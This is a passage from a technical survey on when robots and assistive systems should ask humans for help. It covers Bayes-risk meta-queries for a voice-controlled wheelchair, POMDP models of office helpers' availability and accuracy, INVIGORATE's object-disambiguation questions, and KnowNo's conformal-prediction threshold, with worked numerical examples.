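Each user model has to be combined with each state of the conversation. The simulated conversation had seven states: a start, an end and five destinations. Four user models therefore make 28 combined states, and 48 make 336. The time the solver spends on matrix calculations grows almost with the cube of the number of states, so 12 times as many states means roughly 1,700 times as much work. The solver also has to handle many more possible beliefs.

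When users scored every action, Doshi and Roy could get around this problem by planning roughly at first and refining the plan only for the preferences that still seemed likely. They could not do the same with meta-queries, because each answer bears on many preferences at once. The wheelchair must also learn how likely each keyword is for each destination, and listing every combination of those probabilities makes the number of states grow exponentially.

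### The Bayes-risk rule

Doshi and Roy therefore drew a small sample of plausible user models and solved each one separately, instead of trying to solve one enormous POMDP. They then compared the results. A user model here is a complete set of assumptions about one person, covering what the person's words mean, how often the recognizer gets them wrong, and how much each mistake matters. Fifteen models were enough in practice.

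The wheelchair then chooses an action as follows:

1. Each model i has its own belief bᵢ about the destination, based on the conversation so far.
2. For each action a, the wheelchair looks up Qᵢ(bᵢ, a), the long-run reward it can expect under model i if it takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards.
3. It subtracts the value of the best action under that model, aᵢ*. The result is 0 for the best action and negative for any other.
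4. It averages these differences over the models, weighting each by its current probability wᵢ. This gives the Bayes risk of the action:

   BR(a) = Σ wᵢ [Qᵢ(bᵢ, a) − Qᵢ(bᵢ, aᵢ*)]

5. It finds the action a′ whose Bayes risk is closest to 0.
6. If the expected loss from a′ is greater than ξ, the fixed price of a meta-query, it asks a meta-query. Otherwise it takes a′.

Suppose the wheelchair has just heard something like "copy". In 12 of the 15 models, the best action is to drive to the copy machine, and confirming first is worth 2 less. In the other three, the best action is to confirm, and driving is worth 45 less. If all the models are equally likely, driving has an expected loss of 3/15 × 45 = 9, and confirming has an expected loss of 12/15 × 2 = 1.6. A meta-query carries a penalty of 5, so the wheelchair confirms instead. It doesn't need to resolve the models' disagreement about the best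 action, because confirming is at most 2 worse than the best action in any of them.

Now suppose the wheelchair knows less about this user. In eight models the user hates needless questions, and confirming loses 10. In the other seven the user hates wrong trips, and driving loses 45. The expected loss is 5.3 for confirming and 21 for driving, both above 5, so the wheelchair asks what it should do.

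In step 6, the sign in Doshi and Roy's text doesn't match their formula. They write that the wheelchair asks when the Bayes risk is less than the penalty for a meta-query, but their formula for the risk never gives a positive number, so the wheelchair would always ask. Doshi, Pineau and Roy (2008) give the correct test, BR(a′) < −ξ, in *Reinforcement Learning with Limited Reinforcement*. Doshi-Velez, Pineau and Roy (2012), in an expanded version with the same title, confirm that the risk is never positive.

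The rule measures the value of information, because the smallest expected loss equals the value of a perfect answer about the user. It is also a one-step lookahead, which Doshi and colleagues compare to QMDP, a shortcut that assumes the agent will know the state after its next action. Their rule makes that assumption only about the user model. Each sampled POMDP fully accounts for uncertainty about the destination, so the wheelchair still has good reason to ask ordinary questions. Without meta-queries, though, it would never take an action to learn about the user.

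A meta-query that teaches the wheelchair a new word may save questions on every later trip, which matters for a machine that somebody uses every day. The rule ignores this benefit because its shortcut assumes that the wheelchair will soon know the user anyway. The rule also assumes that the answer will be right, which makes a meta-query look more valuable than it is. These two errors work in opposite directions, but they may not cancel out.

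After a meta-query, the wheelchair gives more weight to the models that would have recommended what the user chose. From time to time it also draws a new sample of models. To do this, it uses completed conversations to estimate which keywords tend to go with which destinations, and it rules out any model whose best policy contradicts past answers to meta-queries. In *Spoken Language Interaction with Model Uncertainty*, Doshi and Roy (2008) identify the search for models that fit these answers as the slowest part of the method.

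Drawing new models matters because an old sample can make the wheelchair overconfident. If one model has almost all the weight, there is hardly any disagreement left and the Bayes risk is close to 0, even if all fifteen models are poor and that one is only the best of them. The wheelchair would then stop asking questions even though it still needed help.

Doshi and colleagues also tested the rule on standard POMDP problems with some of the model's parameters hidden from the agent. In the tiger problem, an agent that could ask an expert for the right action finished 33 points below the optimal reward on average. An agent that did not learn finished 47 below, and one that learned only from its observations finished 51 below. In a larger problem, where a robot moves through a hallway, the agent was still asking at nearly every step after 50 attempts. It asked less once the researchers told it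 which positions it could reach from each place. The rule can make an agent ask very often when it starts out knowing little.

### The trial with four users

Four people each had 12 to 15 conversations with the wheelchair's dialogue manager, over 20 to 25 minutes. In all 57 conversations, it never tried to drive anyone to a wrong place. The share of conversations with a meta-query fell from 79% in the first half of the trial to 48% in the second. The fall is clearer when Doshi and Roy count how often a user had already asked for the same place:

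| Request for a place | Number of requests | With a meta-query | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 29 | 22 | 76% |
| Second | 15 | 11 | 73% |
| Third | 8 | 2 | 25% |

For these tests they shortened the meta-query. The wheelchair said that it was confused and asked what to do, and the user picked an action in a window on the screen. One user asked for "the forecast", a word that the wheelchair had not yet linked to anything, and chose "show weather". When the same user later asked for the forecast again, the wheelchair had learned enough from the meta-query to guess what the word meant, but not enough to act without checking. It asked an ordinary question, whether the user wanted the weather, and then gave it.

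Another user wanted tea from the kitchen. The wheelchair's vocabulary did not include "kitchen", and the recognizer transcribed "coffee" as "copy". After three open questions, the wheelchair asked what to do, and the user told it to confirm the coffee machine area. It needed several more questions before it set off. In a later conversation, the recognizer made the same mistake, but the wheelchair correctly asked about the coffee machine.

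Doshi and Roy warn that their trials were too small for strong conclusions, and that they could not separate the effects of the wheelchair's learning from those of its novelty. New users tried out different destinations and phrases, which would have produced many early meta-queries even without learning. The drop between the second and third requests is statistically significant, but there were only eight third requests, so one more meta-query among them would have raised the share from 25% to 38%.

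The clean driving record is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the conversations are independent, 57 without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5%. Nobody in this trial used a version without meta-queries, so it can't show how many wrong trips the questions prevented. Doshi and Roy also did not report how users felt about the questions, although the design was meant to suit each person's patience.

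The method learns how much a user minds confirmations and open questions, but it applies the same penalty to meta-queries for everybody. A user who hates all questions can teach the wheelchair to confirm less often, but cannot raise the penalty for asking what it should do. The method also assumes that somebody will always answer. That is reasonable when the user is sitting in the wheelchair, but less so for a robot that depends on passers-by, who may be busy or mistaken.

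## Office robots that ask passers-by for help

A delivery robot in an office building has no rider, so if it loses track of its position it has to ask whoever is nearby. The oracular POMDP of Nicholas Armstrong-Crews and Manuela Veloso (2007) assumed that the robot could ask a helper from anywhere, for a constant penalty, and that the helper always answered correctly. *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011) replaced this ideal helper with the people who work in the building.

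### A model of the helper

Their model is the human observation provider POMDP (HOP-POMDP). An office worker in this model can tell the robot where it is, but not what to do next. Four quantities describe each person:

- location, the office where the person sits, which is the only place the robot can ask them;
- availability (α), the probability that they answer at all;
- accuracy (η), the probability that an answer is correct if they give one;
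- cost of asking (λ), which can differ from person to person.

The robot therefore gets a correct answer with probability αη, a wrong one with probability α(1 − η), and no answer with probability 1 − α. It incurs the penalty λ only if the person answers. Rosenthal and her coauthors reason that a request doesn't bother someone who ignores it, so the robot can still try people who are seldom in. This calculation doesn't include the robot's waiting time.

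A planner can use these numbers to decide whether to take a longer route to reach a better helper. Suppose reaching the laboratory is worth 100 points, and the robot finds it 60% of the time unaided but always after a correct answer. Each answer deducts 1 point, and helpers who answer are always right. If the helper on the short route answers 20% of the time, that route is worth 0.2 × 99 + 0.8 × 60 = 67.8 points. A longer route past someone who answers 80% of the time is worth 91.2 points before the extra travel is counted, so the robot should take it unless that travel deducts more than 23.4 points.

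Rosenthal and colleagues applied the model to a part of their building with 37 offices, using availability figures from an earlier study of the occupants. The planner chose a longer path with more people available over the shortest one. They concluded that this would increase the number of successful trips, but they compared only the routes.

The robot in this model can only ask where it is. Burks, Ray and colleagues (2021) describe this as a drawback in *HARPS*, and let a simulated search drone ask a remote operator about the position and movements of the target it is chasing. The drone caught the target about twice as often with the operator's help as it did alone.

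### One question in a five-state problem

Rosenthal and colleagues tested their method on a small benchmark. The robot starts in state 1 and must try to reach state 5, which has a reward of 10, while avoiding state 4, which has a reward of −10. It first passes through room 2 or room 3, each with one occupant. From the start, action B leads to room 2 with probability 0.75 and otherwise to room 3, while action C reverses these probabilities. To reach state 5, the robot must then take C from room 2 or B from room 3. It can't tell which room it is in unless the occupant tells it, and an answer subtracts 1 from the robot's total reward.

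Suppose the robot has taken B, so its belief in room 2 is 0.75. If it doesn't ask, its best guess is worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5. Now let both occupants have an availability of 0.7, and let a wrong answer name the other room:

| | Always right | Right half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Value if the person answers | 10 − 1 = 9 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Value if nobody answers | 5 | 5 |
| Value of asking | 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.8 | 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.3 |
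| Value of not asking | 5 | 5 |
| Best choice | ask | don't ask |

An answer that is right half the time leaves the belief at 0.75, so the robot incurs the cost of asking and learns nothing. The occupant's answer can change the robot's decision only if it is more accurate than the robot's own guess, which is right 75% of the time. For the benefit to exceed the cost of 1, accuracy must be above 80%. Availability doesn't affect this cutoff but scales the gain, which is 0.7 × (20η − 16) here once the accuracy η exceeds 75%.

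Silence can also be evidence. Suppose both occupants are always right, but the one in room 2 answers 70% of the time and the one in room 3 only 40%. Heading for room 3 is worth 8.0, while heading for room 2 is worth about 6.4. The robot goes wrong only if it ends up in the room it wasn't aiming for and nobody there corrects it, so it most needs a reliable answer there. If it heads for room 3 and hears nothing, it is probably in room 3.

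### Asking the same person twice

The agent in the tiger problem gets an independent reading each time it listens. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that a robot may learn nothing new by asking the same person again. Someone who is out of the office is still out ten seconds later, and someone who has misunderstood where the robot is will probably repeat the mistake.

Even sensor readings can be only partly independent. *Symbiotic-Autonomous Service Robots for User-Requested Tasks in a Multi-Floor Building* (Veloso, Biswas and colleagues, 2012) describes CoBot-2, an office robot whose localization software gives each laser ray less weight than it would have alone, because the rays' errors are correlated. Asking one person the same question twice is the extreme case, since the second answer may add no information.

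A standard POMDP planner that ignores this goes wrong in two ways. First, if it assumed that every request had a fresh 70% chance of an answer and that silence carried no penalty, it would expect the robot to be able to keep asking until somebody replied. With perfect answers, it would value this plan at 9 instead of the true 7.8. Unless it discounted the delay, it would also assign a value of 9 to asking an occupant who answers 5% of the time. It would then have no reason to prefer a better helper, and the robot could end up waiting outside an empty office.

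The second concerns wrong answers. Suppose both occupants always answer and are right 80% of the time, and the robot again starts out believing that it is probably in room 2. Asking once then brings no net gain, so the expected reward is 5 whether the robot asks once or not at all. A planner that treats repeated answers as independent will keep asking if the occupant first says "room 3". It stops when "room 3" answers outnumber "room 2" answers by three, or when the answers favor room 2. It calculates an expected reward of about 6.6 for this plan.

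If the occupant in fact gives the same answer every time, the robot gets "room 3" three times and raises its belief in room 3 to 0.96. The correct figure is 0.57, as it was after the first answer. The three questions reduce the robot's reward by 3 but provide only one piece of evidence. Its average reward is 4.3, which is less than if it had never asked.

Rosenthal and colleagues deal with the first problem by having the robot ask once. If nobody answers, it uses the QMDP shortcut to choose the best action other than asking. The second problem seems to call for a similar rule, where the robot counts each person's answer to a question once and asks somebody else if it needs more evidence. This works only if the second person is unlikely to make the same mistake.

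### Learning who will help

The designers of a robot rarely know in advance how available or accurate each person is. Rosenthal and colleagues' learning algorithm, LM-HOP, estimates both while the robot works. The robot usually follows the best policy under its current estimates, but sometimes takes a random action to explore. After each request it updates the estimates as follows:

1. If nobody answers, it lowers its estimate of availability for every person it might have been asking, in proportion to its belief that it was with them.
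2. If somebody answers, it raises those estimates in the same proportion, and adjusts its estimates of accuracy according to how well the answer fits its belief.
3. If a statistical test shows with 95% confidence that an estimate has moved away from the value used in the current plan, it computes a new plan.

In the benchmark, the robot started by assuming that nobody was available. After 5,000 runs, it estimated the two occupants' availability at 67% and 41%, when the true values were 70% and 40%. Both errors are in the direction expected of a robot that isn't sure which room it is in. Such a robot attributes some of one person's silence to the other, which pulls the two estimates together. More runs would not necessarily remove this error.

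The algorithm recomputed its plan 20 to 30 times when it learned only availability, and 30 to 40 times when it learned accuracy too. Earlier methods needed 1,000 to 1,000,000 recomputations on problems of similar size, partly because they kept many candidate models at once. They also relied on a helper who was always right.

Without random exploration, the robot learned very slowly, for the same reason that the wheelchair's dialogue manager never discovered the value of open questions. If the robot believes that nobody will answer, its best policy is never to ask, but it can learn about people only by asking. Starting with the assumption that everybody helps might have worked better here, because the robot would ask immediately and would incur no penalty if nobody answered.

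Exploration reduced the robot's reward, though. A robot that only explored averaged −0.2 per run, LM-HOP averaged 3.0, and the robot that never explored averaged 4.7, compared with 5.6 for one that knew the true values from the start. Rosenthal and colleagues still prefer LM-HOP because the non-exploring robot did very badly whenever it happened to choose the path with the less available person first.

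### Waiting at the elevator

CoBot-2 asked people for help with elevators as well as directions. It had no arms, so it needed somebody to press the button and hold the door. It also asked them to say which car was arriving and when the robot had reached its floor. People who were riding the elevator anyway could do this with little effort.

Veloso and colleagues ran the robot on four floors for two hours every weekday over two weeks. It completed 140 tasks and drove 8.7 km in 9 hours and 13 minutes. It spent a quarter of that time waiting for people, with 1 hour and 2 minutes spent waiting for help with the elevator and 1 hour and 18 minutes waiting for the people who had requested its tasks. The HOP-POMDP assigns no penalty to waiting when nobody answers.

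If nobody helped within five minutes, the robot emailed the research group. If somebody told it the wrong floor, it could detect the mistake from markers on the ceiling outside the elevator, so it didn't have to ask the person whether they were sure. It then planned a new route and asked for help to get back in. Four CoBots went on to cover more than 1,000 km in three years, as Veloso, Biswas and colleagues report in *CoBots*.

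If nobody comes to the elevator, the robot can fetch someone from an office, which is quicker than waiting but interrupts that person's work. In *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, Rosenthal and Veloso (2012) had the robot wait about as long as it expected a search for a helper to take, and then go looking. Compared with going straight to the offices, this halved the number of offices the robot visited on one floor in simulations and cut it by 20% on another, but finding help took longer.

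In their real deployments, people became less available as the robot's novelty wore off, so an estimate from the first few weeks would have been far too optimistic. Over 66 trips between floors, the robot waited an average of one minute for help. The researchers had expected five to ten minutes based on how often people used the elevators, but curious people were following the robot around. In a later test, it waited an average of 190 seconds before leaving to look for someone.

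Rosenthal and Veloso also surveyed 50 people about when they would help such a robot. Their willingness depended on whether they were in a meeting, how often the robot had asked that week, and how recently, so a request can make the next one less likely to succeed. Only 47% would help again within eight hours if they had walked to the elevator and found somebody there who could have helped, compared with 69% if nobody had been there.

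### Busyness and repeated requests

A single availability figure for each person can't represent these effects. *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* (Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, 2021) separates a person's lasting helpfulness from how busy they are and how often the robot has asked them. The data came from 140 people who played office workers in an online game, in which a robot sometimes asked them to lead it to a room. The players led it to the right room 29% of the time, declined 21% of the time and ignored it 45% of the time.

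Let h be a person's helpfulness, b their busyness and ρ the share of the last five encounters in which the robot asked for help. The fitted model is:

P(help) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f)), where f = h − 0.05 − 5.90b − 8.60bρ

Busyness is the shortest time in which the person could reach their next task, divided by the time they have. For someone of average helpfulness (h = 0), the formula gives these probabilities:

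| Time pressure | Robot asked in 1 of the last 5 encounters | Robot asked in all 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (b = 0) | 49% | 49% |
| Just enough time to help (b = 1/7) | 24% | 11% |
| Barely enough for their own task (b = 1/3) | 7% | under 1% |

How often the robot asks matters only when people have something else to do. People also differ greatly in how helpful they are. For someone one standard deviation more helpful than average, the 24% in the middle row rises to 78%.

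The robot can't observe how helpful a person is (h), so it keeps a belief about h and may ask a stranger for help partly to learn about h. Because the model mispredicted 22% of people's responses, Nanavati and colleagues slowed the robot's learning so that one refusal would not change its belief too much.

They tested the planner on another 100 people, with a reward of 1 for each correct room and a penalty of 0.2 for each request. The robot met each person 20 times and asked for help 7.8 times on average. A version that accounted for only the individual, much like the HOP-POMDP, asked 10.4 times, and one that accounted for only the circumstances asked 9.6 times. The full planner still received slightly more help than either, and its average reward was 2.7, compared with 1.8 and 1.9. The participants were playing a game with only one person in the building, so the results may not carry over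 to a real office. Nanavati and colleagues also warn that a robot that seeks out helpful people could unfairly burden them, particularly women.

### When asking affects trust

A request may also change what people think of the robot. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, studied a simulated robot that picks objects off shelves while a supervisor watches. The supervisor is always available to help, but may also step in without being asked. The hidden state is whether the supervisor's trust is high or low. The robot's reward is 3 for a successful pick, 1 for asking the supervisor to do it, 0 if the supervisor interrupts and −4 for a failed pick.

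On hard picks, the robot succeeds 75% of the time, so an uninterrupted attempt is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25. The researchers estimated from the first group's behavior that supervisors let the robot proceed 94% of the time when trust was high and 43% when it was low. Attempting the pick is therefore worth about 1.18 with high trust and 0.54 with low trust, while asking is always worth 1. The optimal policy is to ask on hard picks unless the robot's belief that trust is high exceeds about 0.73, and never to ask on easy ones.

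With a second group of 18 people, this policy had a median score of 84, compared with 69 for a policy that ignored trust and never asked. Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that asking on a hard pick can also repair trust, because it makes the robot look cautious. They estimate that this turns low trust into high trust 13% of the time, but the standard error is 17 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero. The policy doesn't seem to depend on this effect, since the immediate rewards alone give a threshold of 0.73.

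## Asking which object is meant: a POMDP robot and a language-model robot

Mangalindan and colleagues' simulated robot asked for help when a pick was physically hard. A robot can also grip an object perfectly but pick the wrong one, because the person said "the cup" and there are two cups on the table. INVIGORATE, a robot system from 2021, handles this ambiguity with a POMDP that assigns separate penalties to asking and to grasping the wrong object. In KnowNo, from 2023, a language model scores several possible next steps, and the robot asks whenever more than one passes a threshold set to reach a target success rate.

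### INVIGORATE: separate penalties for questions and mistakes

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2021) built *INVIGORATE*, a robot that retrieves an object from a cluttered pile after a person describes it. One neural network detects the objects, and another scores how well each fits the description. A third predicts which objects block others and where to grip them, and a fourth generates questions such as "Do you mean the cup on top?"

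These networks make mistakes, especially when objects hide one another, so the planner treats their outputs as noisy observations. To build the observation model, the researchers ran the networks on cluttered scenes with known answers and estimated how often each score occurs for targets and for other objects. The robot's belief includes the probability that each object is a target and, for each pair of objects, the probability that one blocks the other.

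The robot can ask about an object, go for an object (first removing whatever blocks it), or clear everything away to look underneath. The rewards are:

- −2 for each question;
- −10 for grasping an object that isn't a target, or for clearing the target away;
- 0 for grasping the only object that fits the description;
- −10 + 10/n for grasping one of n objects that all fit.

Zhang and colleagues chose the last rule by trial to encourage the robot to ask. Its formula, −10 + 10/n, also gives the average reward for picking at random among n objects when the person wants only one.

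Suppose the table holds two cups that fit "the cup" equally well, and the person wants one of them. Grasping either cup without asking has an expected reward of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−10) = −5. If the robot first asks about the left cup, it will know which one to take whatever the answer, so its total reward is the −2 for asking. The robot should therefore ask. If the description made one cup the likelier choice, with probability p, grasping that cup at once would lose 10(1 − p) on average, and asking would be better whenever p was below 0.8.

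The planner assumes that people answer truthfully and that the robot hears them correctly, whereas the nursing-home robot and the wheelchair both allowed for misheard speech. A "yes" therefore rules out every other object, while a "no" rules out the object asked about and leaves the robot's belief about the others unchanged. If the robot had given each cup only a 50% chance of being a target, a "no" about the left cup would leave the right one at 50%. Asking another question, at −2, would be better than grasping the right cup, at −5. This second question is redundant if the person must mean one of the two visible cups, but it makes sense in a pile where the intended cup may be hidden.

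To choose an action, the robot searches through every sequence of up to three questions and answers, as in the tiger problem. With five identical cups, one question lowers the chance of a wrong grasp from 4/5 to 3/5. This gain exactly equals the penalty of 2 for asking, so a robot that looks only one step ahead sees no benefit in a question. Planning up to three questions raises the expected reward from −8 to −6.8. With seven cups, three questions are not enough to justify asking, so the robot would grasp at random and average about −8.6. If it were prepared to ask up to six questions, it would average −7.7.

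The researchers tested the robot on 100 requests from 10 participants, who chose objects in 10 cluttered scenes. It retrieved the right object 83% of the time, compared with 68% for a baseline that used similar networks but always followed their most likely answer. For half of the requests, the participants saw the pile first and were encouraged to choose difficult objects. INVIGORATE succeeded on 80% of these and the baseline on 60%. INVIGORATE asked an average of 0.65 questions and made 0.5 extra grasps per request.

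Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time:

- Without questions, the success rate fell by about 17 points, mostly because the robot grasped the wrong object. This is roughly the baseline's level, so asking seems to account for most of the improvement.
- Without a memory of earlier images and answers, the robot still succeeded often but asked the most questions, which the researchers describe as annoying.
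- With a simple rule in place of the three-question search, the robot asked slightly fewer questions and failed more often. The difference in total reward was not statistically significant even after 200 trials.

The 83% measures how well the robot chose objects more than how well it handled them, because the experimenter removed an object by hand whenever the robot failed to grip it. The experimenter also answered every question truthfully.

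The robot sometimes failed because it was confident about the wrong object. One person asked for "remote" and meant a black one at the back, partly hidden by other objects. The network gave the black remote a very low score, so the robot took a white one without asking. The POMDP can correct for random errors that its observation model describes, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't fully handle systematic ones.

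### KnowNo: asking until a target is met

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, give the example of a robot that has to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. KnowNo decides what to do as follows:

1. A language model reads a text description of the scene and the instruction, and proposes four different next steps.
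2. The program adds "an option not listed here", shuffles the five options and labels them A to E.
3. The language model chooses the correct letter. The probability it gives each letter is that option's score.
4. The program discards every option that scores below a threshold.
5. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

The letters matter because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length. When the researchers scored full sentences instead of letters, the robot's rate of asking for help rose from 18% to 32% on one set of tasks and from 79% to 100% on another.

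The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. It needs calibration data, here 400 example scenarios in which a person has marked the correct step. Labeling them took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

A smaller example shows how this works. Suppose there are nine calibration scenarios, and the language model gives the correct option these scores, from highest to lowest: 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.10. With N scenarios and a permitted failure rate of ε, the threshold is the score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. For a target of 80%, that is position 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is 0.35. For 90%, it is position 9, and the threshold drops to 0.10. (Ren and colleagues work with 1 minus the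 score, so their formula takes a high quantile of these errors.)

| Instruction | Scores of the leading options | 80% target (threshold 0.35) | 90% target (threshold 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Place the bowl in the microwave" | plastic 0.55, metal 0.40 | ask | ask |
| "Bring me that soda" | Coke 0.75, Sprite 0.20 | bring the Coke | ask |

The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If a new scenario is drawn from the same source as the nine old ones, its correct option's score is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth when added to their scores. In eight of those ten positions, it is at least as high as the eighth-highest old score, so the correct option stays in the set at least 80% of the time. With only a few calibration scenarios, an unlucky sample can give a poor threshold. Ren and colleagues therefore choose a slightly more conservative threshold, so that 99% of possible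 calibration sets would meet the target.

The method does not require the language model's scores to be accurate. If the model often gives the right option a low score, it does so in the calibration data too, which lowers the threshold and makes the robot ask more. In kitchen tasks, GPT-3.5 was biased toward the letters D and E. It still met the target, but asked for help 86% of the time, compared with 67% for PaLM 2, the main model in the study.

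The guarantee also requires that new tasks resemble the calibration tasks, that the text describe the scene correctly, that the person choose correctly when asked, and that the robot be able to carry out the chosen step. For tasks with several steps, the program calibrates on the lowest score that any correct step receives, so that the guarantee covers the whole task.

In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls around a table, with a target success rate of 85%. Its success rate stayed close to the target for all three kinds of ambiguity the researchers tested. The robot asked for help in 18% of tasks when an object had an unusual name, such as "receptacle" for a bowl. This rose to 69% when the position was vague ("next to") and 79% when the number was vague ("a few").

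The researchers also ran two experiments with real robots. In one, an arm sorted toy food by a person's likes and dislikes, with information about only some of them. In the other, a mobile robot fetched, stored or threw away things in an office kitchen.

| | Sorting food | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 75% | 85% |
| Correct plans without help | 41% | 62% |
| Correct plans with KnowNo | 76% | 87% |
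| Completed tasks with KnowNo | 74% | 76% |
| Asked for help | 58% of steps, 92% of trials | 67% of tasks |

The kitchen robot completed fewer tasks than the target because its movements succeeded only about 86% of the time, and the guarantee doesn't cover failed movements. Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler method that adds options until their scores reach a chosen total. When the two methods produced correct plans at similar rates, the simpler one asked for help in 72% of the sorting steps and 81% of the kitchen tasks. KnowNo asked 14 percentage points less often in both, though it still asked in most tasks, many of which the researchers had made ambiguous on purpose.

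A low help rate can also reflect luck. In one scenario, the instruction was "Put the soda in the drawer", and there were two drawers. KnowNo kept only the top-drawer option, which Ren and colleagues attribute to the language model's bias toward top drawers. The person happened to mean that drawer, so this counted as a success without help, although the robot should have asked.

### The same bowls with different stakes

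KnowNo's threshold, like any fixed threshold, does not depend on the stakes. Suppose the probability is 0.7 that the user means the plastic bowl and 0.3 that they mean the metal one, and that KnowNo's scores match these probabilities. With a threshold of 0.35, KnowNo keeps only the plastic bowl and acts, however large the penalty for a mistake. Under INVIGORATE's rule, the robot would ask if the penalty for the wrong bowl were above about 6.7.

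A user who worries about fires can set a higher target for KnowNo, but the robot will then ask more often about sodas and fruit too. If the scores are accurate and there are two options, a threshold of 0.35 implies that a question is 35% as bad as a mistake, and a threshold of 0.10 implies 10%. INVIGORATE's rewards set this ratio at 20%. In KnowNo, the ratio follows from the target and the tasks in the calibration data, and nobody chooses it directly.

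The mixture of tasks matters because the guarantee is an average over all of them. If half the tasks are easy and the robot always gets them right, it can meet a target of 85% overall while succeeding on only 70% of the ambiguous ones. Adding easy tasks to the calibration data raises the threshold, so the robot asks fewer questions about the hard ones.

INVIGORATE's designers had to choose the penalties and build an observation model, and the method does not predict how often the robot will succeed. If the robot's beliefs are overconfident, it asks too few questions, whereas KnowNo's calibration would detect the overconfidence and lower the threshold.

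The two systems' tasks were too different for their results to show which is better. One question is enough for KnowNo to choose among three cups because it can show all the remaining options at once, while INVIGORATE would need 1.7 questions on average because it asks about one object at a time.

Later theoretical work suggests how to bring payoffs back into conformal prediction. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that a cautious agent that knows only which answers are in the set should choose the action with the best worst case. Suppose the agent can ask a question, with a payoff of −2. If the set contains the plastic and metal bowls and a mistake has a payoff of −10, the worst case for acting is −10, so the agent should ask. If the set contains two similar mugs and a mistake has a payoff of −1, it should take one without asking. This rule accounts for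 the stakes but ignores how likely each option in the set is.

Designers usually try to make these sets as small as possible, but *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) points out that smaller sets need not reduce the losses from the decisions that follow. It proposes choosing the sets to reduce those losses instead. Smaller sets don't guarantee fewer questions either. If one task has a set of one option and another has a set of four, the average size is 2.5 and the robot needs to ask one question. If both tasks have two options, the average falls to 2 but the robot needs to ask two questions.

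### What KnowNo's successors changed

*Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac, 2024), which builds on KnowNo, questions how to measure KnowNo's performance. In one example, a robot asked to bring a soda offers a choice of Coke, Sprite and an apple. If the person wanted the Coke, this counts as a success, even though an apple isn't a soda. A low help rate isn't necessarily good either, because the robot should ask when an instruction is ambiguous.

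They therefore measure over-asking as the share of clear tasks in which the robot is uncertain. Their "overstep rate" is the share of the robot's confident decisions that are wrong. Their planner retrieves worked examples of reasoning about similar instructions before it scores the options. *LBAP* (2024) also tries to improve the scores, by considering whether each option is feasible.

Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) built *AmbiK*, a test of 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions. In one pair, one instruction tells the robot to pour coffee into "a ceramic mug" and the other says only "a mug", when there is also a glass one. The researchers expect a good robot to ask about personal preferences, but not about whether to wash the vegetables for a salad. KnowNo, the feasibility method and a third conformal method all performed poorly. The researchers concluded that a language model's output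 probabilities are probably a poor measure of its uncertainty. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models, so newer models might do better.

When a model's scores are poor, conformal prediction can compensate only by asking for help more often. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) instead train the language model to produce smaller sets of options. During training, they repeatedly recompute the threshold and penalize the model when a wrong option passes the threshold as well as the right one. They tested this with a small model that moved an agent around a grid to find and carry objects. With a target success rate of 95%, the share of steps where the model needed help fell from 12.7% with ordinary training to 9.7%, and the share of missions it completed without help rose from 41% to 50%. Both versions succeeded in 98.7% of missions, well above the target, so they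 were probably still asking more than necessary.

The grid missions gave clear instructions, such as "pick up the yellow ball", but the agent needed help with steps such as turning left. Its questions made up for the model's lack of skill, not for anything the person left out. KnowNo treats uncertainty from an ambiguous instruction and uncertainty from a missing skill in the same way. However, a person can settle an ambiguity with one word, but may have to take over the controls if the robot lacks a skill.

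*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) distinguishes unclear requests from cases where none of the robot's candidate movements fits. The robot samples ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each and describes it in words. A vision-language model scores these descriptions along with "none of the above", and conformal prediction uses the scores to narrow the options. If only one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to guide the arm and learns from the correction.

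They also changed the scores in a way that addresses the drawer problem. Suppose the instruction is to put a block in the hole on the person's "dominant-hand side", and all ten movements lead to the right-hand hole. Scoring the movements directly makes the right-hand hole look almost certain. The researchers have the model first list what the person might mean, with a probability for each meaning, and then score the movements under each meaning. The possibility that the person is left-handed now adds to the score of "none of the above". Their calibration also requires the set to include every acceptable option, so the robot is less likely to guess an unstated preference.

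In a task with a cup and two bins, clarifying questions raised the success rate on ambiguous instructions by 15 points over an earlier method that didn't ask. There were 20 ambiguous trials, so the difference is three trials. The robot needed a person's input for 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when the person decided when to step in. Yuan and colleagues counted a clarifying question as one step of intervention, so a question adds much less to this percentage than a long physical correction does.

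A robot may also be able to find the answer by looking. In *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026), the robot moves to get a better view of the objects. It asks only if it has seen enough of the scene and still can't tell what the person wants. Its question can mention labels and details it found while looking.

Newer robots often use a single network to turn images and instructions directly into movements, so there is no short list of options to score. *INSIGHT* (2025) tested several ways for such a robot to decide when to request help and found conformal prediction useful mainly as a baseline for diagnosis. It recommends methods designed for long sequences of actions.

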